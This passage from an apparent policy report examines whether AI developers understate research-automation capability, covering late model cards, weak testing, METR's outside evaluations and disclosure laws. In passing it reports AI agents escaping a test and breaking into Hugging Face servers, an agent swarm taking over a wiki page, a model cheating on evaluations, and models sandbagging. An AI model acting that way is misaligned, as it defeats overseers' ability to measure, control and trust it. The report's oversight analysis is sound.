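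Strategic underreporting involves publishing a finding that is too low, so it doesn't include cases where a developer publishes no finding, although that might conceal just as much. A company without a threshold has less reason to understate its research automation because it has no duties to avoid, but it also has less reason to measure it.

### Missing and late results

In 2025, several developers released models before the documents meant to accompany them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some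 by outside testers.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized the omission. The practice of covering only some versions of a model continued into 2026, when OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking left out the Pro version.

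A late card is not in itself evidence of understatement, because the delay may have held back a high result, a low one or an unfinished test. But it leaves customers and critics without the results during the first weeks, when attention is greatest. Developers also decide for themselves which models to call "experimental" or "not at the frontier", so a company could use these labels to avoid reporting on a model that its own researchers rely on.

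OpenAI has been slow to disclose incidents as well as test results. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI addressed the incident publicly within days. The omission made its agents look safer, but it did not make them look less capable at research.

### Weak tests

In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman published an essay about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that the companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He also argued that they put too little effort into elicitation, so the scores understated what the models could do, and that they disclosed too little for outsiders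 to estimate by how much.

The second criticism describes an error that would make models look less capable than they are, though most of Stein-Perlman's essay concerns biological and cyber risks rather than AI research automation. The essay's evidence supports a charge of weak testing. It doesn't show strategic underreporting, which would require a case in which a company had a higher score from a better test and published the lower one.

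OpenAI's 2026 cards partly address the first criticism. The biology section of the Astra card gives the threshold, the expert baseline and the score, so readers can judge the conclusion for themselves. The self-improvement section still has the fault Stein-Perlman described, because it gives a strong result and a conclusion without explaining how one leads to the other. The GPT-5.6 cards made some progress on elicitation. They included results at several levels of reasoning effort in July, and in August they stated a policy of testing capabilities at the maximum level.

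### Selection that makes models look better

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves overstating models' performance rather than underreporting it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

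Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the score even when all of them are equally good. If 27 equally good versions have ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the true level on average. A company that tests only one version does not get this advantage.

LMArena, which operates the ranking, disputed the study, saying that any developer could test privately and that it published a score only for the version a developer released. That policy would reduce the effect of luck if new votes kept coming in after the release, because a lucky rating drifts back towards the true one. A developer would still benefit from testing 27 genuinely different versions and learning which one voters like.

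When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited the second-place LMArena ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could use the same method in reverse, running its research tests on several checkpoints and reporting on the weakest one it could plausibly call the release version. That would be harder to excuse than what Meta did, because a safety test is supposed to find the most a model can do. Meta could say that it was showing its model at its best, as companies are expected to do when selling a product.

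### Shown understatement

None of the cases above shows OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI publishing a result on research automation when it already had better evidence. The closest case is OpenAI's September finding, where the usage data suggested a higher level than the tests did. But OpenAI released that data itself three days later, and the data is too ambiguous to prove that Astra had reached High.

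METR found gaps of this kind in Anthropic's record by reading evidence that Anthropic had chosen to show it. The same review at another company might reveal smaller gaps or much larger ones, so METR's findings do not establish that Anthropic has the worst record.

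## What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator can rerun public benchmarks on a released model, test a model before release with the developer's help, or examine the developer's internal data and interview its staff. METR has done all three. The closer evaluators get to evidence a developer might hide, the more they depend on that developer for access and for permission to publish.

| Kind of check | What the evaluator gets | Understatement it can catch | Understatement it will probably miss |
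|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning benchmarks | The released model and public tests | A published score that the released model easily beats | A stronger internal model, or an acceleration factor that is too low |
| Testing before release | An unreleased model, sometimes with its full written reasoning | Poor elicitation by the developer, or a weak early checkpoint | A stronger model that the developer didn't hand over |
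| Reviewing internal evidence | Private reports, usage data and interviews | A public finding lower than the private one | Records the developer withholds and facts staff keep to themselves |

### Rerunning published tests

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Both figures could be accurate. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

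That gap made the model look better than the product customers received, which is the opposite of underreporting, and FrontierMath tests mathematics, not AI research. But if a developer published 10% and an outsider then got 25%, the developer could offer the same explanations, that the outsider had better tools or spent more on computing, and it might well be right. A rerun can show that a published score understated what the model can do, but not whether the developer had already seen the higher score.

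Small gaps may also be due to chance. If a developer publishes 40% on a test of 100 tasks and an outsider gets 50%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. These figures assume that the two runs use independent samples of tasks. Using the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. OpenAI's debugging test has only 41 tasks, so even with an exact rerun, it would often be unclear whether a gap was due to chance.

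Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun that test or the kernel-writing test, because they depend on the company's own bugs and hardware. Outsiders could run the public exercises behind OpenAI's other three self-improvement tests, but their scores would be on a different scale. The tests most like real AI research are usually the hardest for outsiders to repeat.

Outsiders can instead build their own tests and run them on every company's public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from such testing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A series of such results can't confirm a developer's score on a private test, but it can make a claim of slow progress look implausible.

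METR has rarely tested a model without its developer's involvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download and run without asking the developer.

A developer may have a better model than the released one that outsiders test. For example, no test of the Claude models on sale could have revealed that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 existed or how much research it could do.

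The acceleration factor is even harder for outside evaluators to check, because it depends on how a company uses its models. Two developers could release models with identical benchmark scores while one ran thousands of agents on research and the other ran none. The difference would appear in their computing logs, in how their staff spend their workdays, and perhaps in the quality of later models, but rerunning today's benchmarks would not reveal it.

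### Testing before release

Testing with the developer's help solves some of these problems. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, its coding agent. This access makes it harder for a developer to get a low result through poor tools or a weak early version.

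After Sol's cheating made its time horizon estimate unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If a developer chose its test settings to get low scores, an evaluator that relied on those scores could understate the model's abilities in its own report.

Even with a successful test, an evaluator who gets a low score can't easily tell whether the model is weak, the developer trained it to look weak, or the tester's setup failed to bring out its best work. METR addresses this with an assurance checklist, in which it asks the developer to vouch for the test conditions in writing. OpenAI completed the checklist for GPT-5 in 2025, but the public can't read its full answers. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted some details and specific language about the checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of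 the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

METR did publish the questions from a similar checklist that it sent to Anthropic soon afterwards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces them in full without Anthropic's answers. Several are directly relevant to sandbagging by a developer. METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that:

- it had not trained or modified the model to silently reduce an ability related to its thresholds for autonomy or AI research;
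- METR's access and information were good enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally;
- the model had no known abilities that depended on tools, settings or techniques METR had not received;
- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the model's test results would be misleading;
- it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do.

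A developer can often understate a result by leaving something out. The checklist makes that harder, because a developer that had weakened its model or held back a better tool would have to either decline to confirm a specific statement or lie. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so an engineer who knew an answer was false could object.

Written answers can still be wrong. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model that training has discouraged from writing certain things might underperform on purpose without mentioning it. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a company can sincerely vouch for something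 it hasn't checked. METR caught the mistake only by asking again, and it could not directly verify other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into its newer models.

METR also asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview one person, whose beliefs were not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

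One interview is a weak check. Suppose 50 employees know enough to be worth interviewing, and ten of them have seen a result that contradicts the company's answers. Interviewing one of the 50 at random gives a 20% chance of reaching one of those ten, while interviewing 15 gives a 98% chance. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic in its 2026 study of acceleration. However, volunteers aren't a random sample, and an employee who has seen such a result must also be willing to talk about it.

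### Reviewing internal evidence

Outside evaluators can directly compare a public finding with a private one only by reviewing internal evidence. METR did so and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the private estimate of the company's acceleration was closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested.

METR first tried such a review across several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared private information about the models' capabilities, how the companies used and monitored AI, and trends in the pace of progress. Because METR examined whole companies rather than single products, a developer would have had to mislead METR about which model was best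 to keep its best model out of the assessment, even if that model was unreleased.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down. Reaching this conclusion also required measuring much of what matters for research automation. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR combined the companies' information with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment.

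METR did not use this evidence to check each company's published findings on research automation. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to recruit four rivals, but readers lost a useful test for underreporting. If three of four companies with similar models described heavy automation and the fourth described very little, readers would have reason to question the fourth's account.

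### Who controls publication

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of its private information for publication. Nothing indicates that a company did leave, but readers could not have known if one had. Companies that stayed could redact or anonymize their private information, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without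 a note.

The terms have not become steadily stricter for developers. Anthropic still had its veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues five months after the Frontier Risk Report, because the reviewers had started work under older terms. Anthropic had much less power over METR's November publications on research automation.

| Published | METR's project | The company's power over publication | What METR disclosed about changes |
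|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Test of GPT-5 | OpenAI had to approve the report | Redactions did not affect the conclusions |
| October 2025 | Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Each company could redact its own private information or leave silently | Only redactions METR judged highly relevant |
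| June 2026 | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the summary | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| October 2026 | Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Only minor changes, none to the conclusions |
| November 2026 | Acceleration study and related review | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

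METR argues in a footnote to its GPT-5.6 evaluation that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and that they may reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and not approving conclusions about risk. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information.

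METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also states that OpenAI did not change the conclusions. This is reassuring about that evaluation, but it is little evidence of how the power would be used in a worse case, because if a company blocked an evaluation entirely, there might be no report in which to disclose this.

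The right to disclose redactions, which METR had in November, partly solves this. METR could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on missing evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what the missing evidence meant.

Access also improved that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information might help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It would let evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and reasoning, with the aim that they understand its systems as well as it does. The company was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting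 firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others.

Having several evaluators should help if they all examine research automation, because a developer would then have to mislead all of them or explain why they disagreed. But Accenture and SecureBio may not be examining it, and three evaluators who each study a different risk don't check one another's findings.

### Short tests and goodwill

Some evaluators told Axios in July that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testing groups often have to share one rate-limited connection to a model, so they quickly reach the limit and can't run large tests before launch.

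These limits can make a model look weaker than it is. Say an evaluator plans to run 200 tasks six times each, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run, or 12 billion tokens in total. If the connection allows a billion tokens a day and the model launches in five days, the evaluator must cut the budget to about 4 million tokens per run or drop more than half of the runs. A smaller budget can sharply lower scores on long tasks, as AISI found with its hacking tests. The developer could then cite the evaluator's low score to support its own, without having interfered with the test in any other way.

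An evaluator who complains too loudly may lose all access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thought this problem led to the short tests and limited connections.

METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit, and that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions and considers the project an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat.

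Evaluators should normally leave out claims they can't defend, but this becomes a problem close to a capability threshold, where almost no claim is firmly defensible. An evaluator that suspects a developer's acceleration factor is 2.1 and not 1.9 will rarely have proof. If it voices such doubts only when the evidence is overwhelming, the developer's lower figure will usually go unchallenged. METR publicly said it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, so in that case its relationship with the company did not stop it from raising an uncertain and unwelcome possibility.

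Money is a smaller problem than it looks. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It relies on donations, and its fundraising page on Every.org states that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

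At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the 12 billion tokens in the example above would cost $120,000, or less than 0.2% of that sum. METR could pay for a lot of testing if a company stopped giving it free credits. But it needs the developer's consent to access an unreleased model or a private risk report, and this gives developers much more influence over METR than the credits do.

Confidentiality also makes outside evaluation harder, because fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only researchers working directly on a project may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. During the 2025 sabotage review, only a small team could see Anthropic's draft at first, and METR later got permission to share information about it with the rest of its core staff. Developers have good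 reason to want these restrictions. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators who study a company from the inside need its employees to speak frankly. A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe employees there feel doing so. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

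Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told in conversation, not in writing, that the reason for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR." Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job.

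In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They also denied being the source of a September news article about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

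The other two cases were less directly about METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this with board members and top executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. The letter says Wang had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, after accidentally opening a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

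OpenAI denies punishing the three safety researchers for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations.

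Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and the company may be enforcing a confidentiality rule it never made clear. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what Korbak told METR and which rules applied that day. Neither side has said that the dispute involved results on AI research automation, so the dismissal is not evidence that OpenAI understated those results.

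The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outsiders' access. On 12 September, chief executive Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and the letter urged the company to keep that promise. The dismissals did not prevent METR from publishing a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October.

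The effect on staff who remain is harder to observe. In the earlier example, ten of 50 employees had seen a result that contradicted the company's answers, and 15 interviews would almost certainly include at least one of them. If nine of the ten kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, the chance of interviewing the one who would speak would be only 30%. The evaluator would have the same formal access and could honestly report that the interviews had revealed no inconsistency.

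## What the law requires developers to disclose

Outside evaluators see a developer's private evidence only when the developer agrees, but governments can demand information. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a developer to publish its acceleration factor, and only the European rules mention AI research automation by name.

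California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

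Congress could override both state laws, but so far it has only drafted bills to do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
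| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Research automation named | No | No | Yes, in the code |
| Loss of control named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading statements | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Banned | Finable in answers to the European Commission |
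| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer writes its own thresholds, but ignoring them is a violation. It can still change a threshold it finds inconvenient, but if the change to the framework is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

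The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself meet any of these conditions, so a developer could argue that the act does not cover its acceleration factor at all.

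Developers have made that argument easier by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The contents page lists risk levels for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no heading for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI covers in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Its research thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. It is unclear whether a misleading statement about a threshold in a voluntary document would count as a statement about compliance with the legally required framework.

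When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. The act does not specify how hard the developer must try to get the model's best performance. It also does not require outside testing, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

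These public reports cover only models that the developer makes available to others. For models used inside the company, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A California Assembly analysis lists this confidentiality among the late changes to the bill. The strongest evidence about research automation usually concerns internal models, so at best it will reach a state office that can't show it to the public.

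A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the public and unredacted versions long after publication. METR made this kind of comparison for Anthropic's August risk report.

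The act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added that exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to say nothing about it. This is only partly right, because large developers have to report the results of the assessments their frameworks require, which means they have to disclose something about loss of control. They can probably stay silent about research automation, though, if they have kept it out of the legal framework.

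### New York's RAISE Act

New York first passed a rather different law, then rewrote most of it to match California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the amended law closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the rewrite adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so that a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

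Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists basic items for this report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company could provide all of them without revealing anything about the model's research abilities. More informative details have to come from the safety protocols that large developers must publish.

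Of the differences between the New York and California laws, the penalty for later violations is the most useful for detecting a pattern of underreporting. If each report counted as one violation, a developer that published four misleading reports in a year could owe up to $10 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three), compared with $4 million in California.

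### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's rules cover more developers than California's because their computing threshold is a tenth as high and they set no minimum revenue. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

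*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four risks. One is loss of control, and the code's description of it covers models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the EU AI Act and can show in other ways that it does (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

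The code also covers weak testing, which SB 53 does not address. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimize under-elicitation and match the model's expected use. Examples include adjusting computing time, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. A developer that tested a model with a poor scaffold while its own engineers used a much better one would have trouble defending the result. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find such evaluators despite a proper search.

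Most of the resulting evidence goes to regulators. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the EU market. The code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can leave out commercially sensitive information. A developer might therefore give the AI Office a detailed estimate of research automation but publish only one sentence about it.

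The EU AI Act may not cover models that developers use only internally. Its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased research agent. The Commission could reply that the agent is essential to the company's products because it helps build them.

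Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls. It can fine a company for intentionally or negligently giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.2 billion. Of the three penalties, only the EU's could cost a developer more than a delayed launch.

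### Selling shares

Securities law also requires a company that sells shares to the American public to give investors a prospectus, which is part of a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the company if that statement contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company knew about the falsehood or omission, which is the hardest part of showing that a low figure was strategic.

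The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

Suppose a developer estimates a 44% chance that it has crossed a threshold, and crossing it would force the developer to delay a model worth $5 billion in profit. The expected loss is $2.2 billion, or 11% of the value of a $20 billion company, whose investors would surely want to know. For a $1 trillion company, the loss is about 0.2% of its value, which might not be material by itself. But investors could also care about the speed of its research. At an acceleration factor of 1.5, a developer makes three years' progress in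 two years, and at 1.97 it makes almost four. However, if an evaluator such as METR had already published the 1.97 figure, repeating it in the prospectus might not change the total mix of information much.

Companies tend to be frank about risks in a prospectus because a clear warning gives disappointed buyers less to sue over. The potential damages are also large, since they can cover the fall in the shares' value below the offering price. Listed companies often rely on a legal protection for honest forecasts, but it does not apply to an initial public offering. Companies have no similar incentive to add warnings to a system card.

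Courts have also allowed claims against companies for describing a problem as a possibility when it had already happened, including in a 2021 federal appeals case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. The risk of such claims may explain a change in Anthropic's prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions and found that Anthropic warned in the first that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards, and admitted in the second that this had already happened. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comments some weeks after an offering, so outsiders may eventually learn whether the staff asked for the change.

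Anthropic announced in the third version that it had met its acceleration threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed its most important finding of the year about research automation.

However, this frankness applies more to bad news than to good. Lawyers add warnings about events that may never happen, so a prospectus can make a danger seem closer than the company believes it is. If a company understates good news, people who buy its shares usually gain when the truth comes out, so they have no loss to sue over. Those who sold too cheaply could sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness. Securities law therefore works best against an understated automation figure when the true figure would have frightened investors, for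 example because it meant delays or lawsuits.

Rule 10b-5 can also apply to a statement in a system card if the statement is connected closely enough to the buying or selling of shares. But in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of the rule on misleading statements covers half-truths but not silence alone. Under that part of the rule, a company that never mentions its acceleration factor is safer than one that describes it vaguely.

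### Protection for employees

An employee who has seen both the private figure and the public one is often the only person who could reveal the difference. SB 53 protects some of these employees when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. The protection doesn't depend on the attorney general winning a case.

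If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the dismissal anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The main limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who measures how much faster a team works with AI may have no such responsibility, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to the government or their managers. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it.

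The act also protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, this gap matters to anyone whose work includes talking to METR, because the act would not protect a candid remark to an evaluator.

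New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but it takes effect through the national laws of member states, so it helps staff in Paris or Dublin more than staff in San Francisco.

The SEC offers the best terms to someone who believes a company has misled investors. Companies can't use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC, and a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

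### "Less than two" under each law

The laws differ in how they would treat a developer that publicly reports "less than two" when its threshold is two and its best estimate is 1.97.

In California, the attorney general would first have to show that the sentence concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's legally required framework. The case might fail at this step if the threshold appeared only in a voluntary policy. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to show that the sentence was materially misleading. A literally true sentence could still violate the act, which bans misleading statements as well as false ones. The developer could reply that the test in its policy was whether the factor had reached two, and that it gave its honest best guess. The good-faith exception would probably protect the developer on those facts alone, but probably not if a manager had sent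 a message asking staff to hide how close the figure was to two.

Experts could also disagree about the 1.97. One might calculate 1.6 from the developer's data and another 2.2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The attorney general could avoid part of this problem by using documents to show what the developer itself believed, which doesn't require a correct measurement.

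New York's act can't apply to a sentence published before 1 January 2027. After that date, the case would look much like California's, except that New York's ban might not cover a sentence in a voluntary risk report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which predates the act's final version, describes the ban as applying to required disclosures and documentation.

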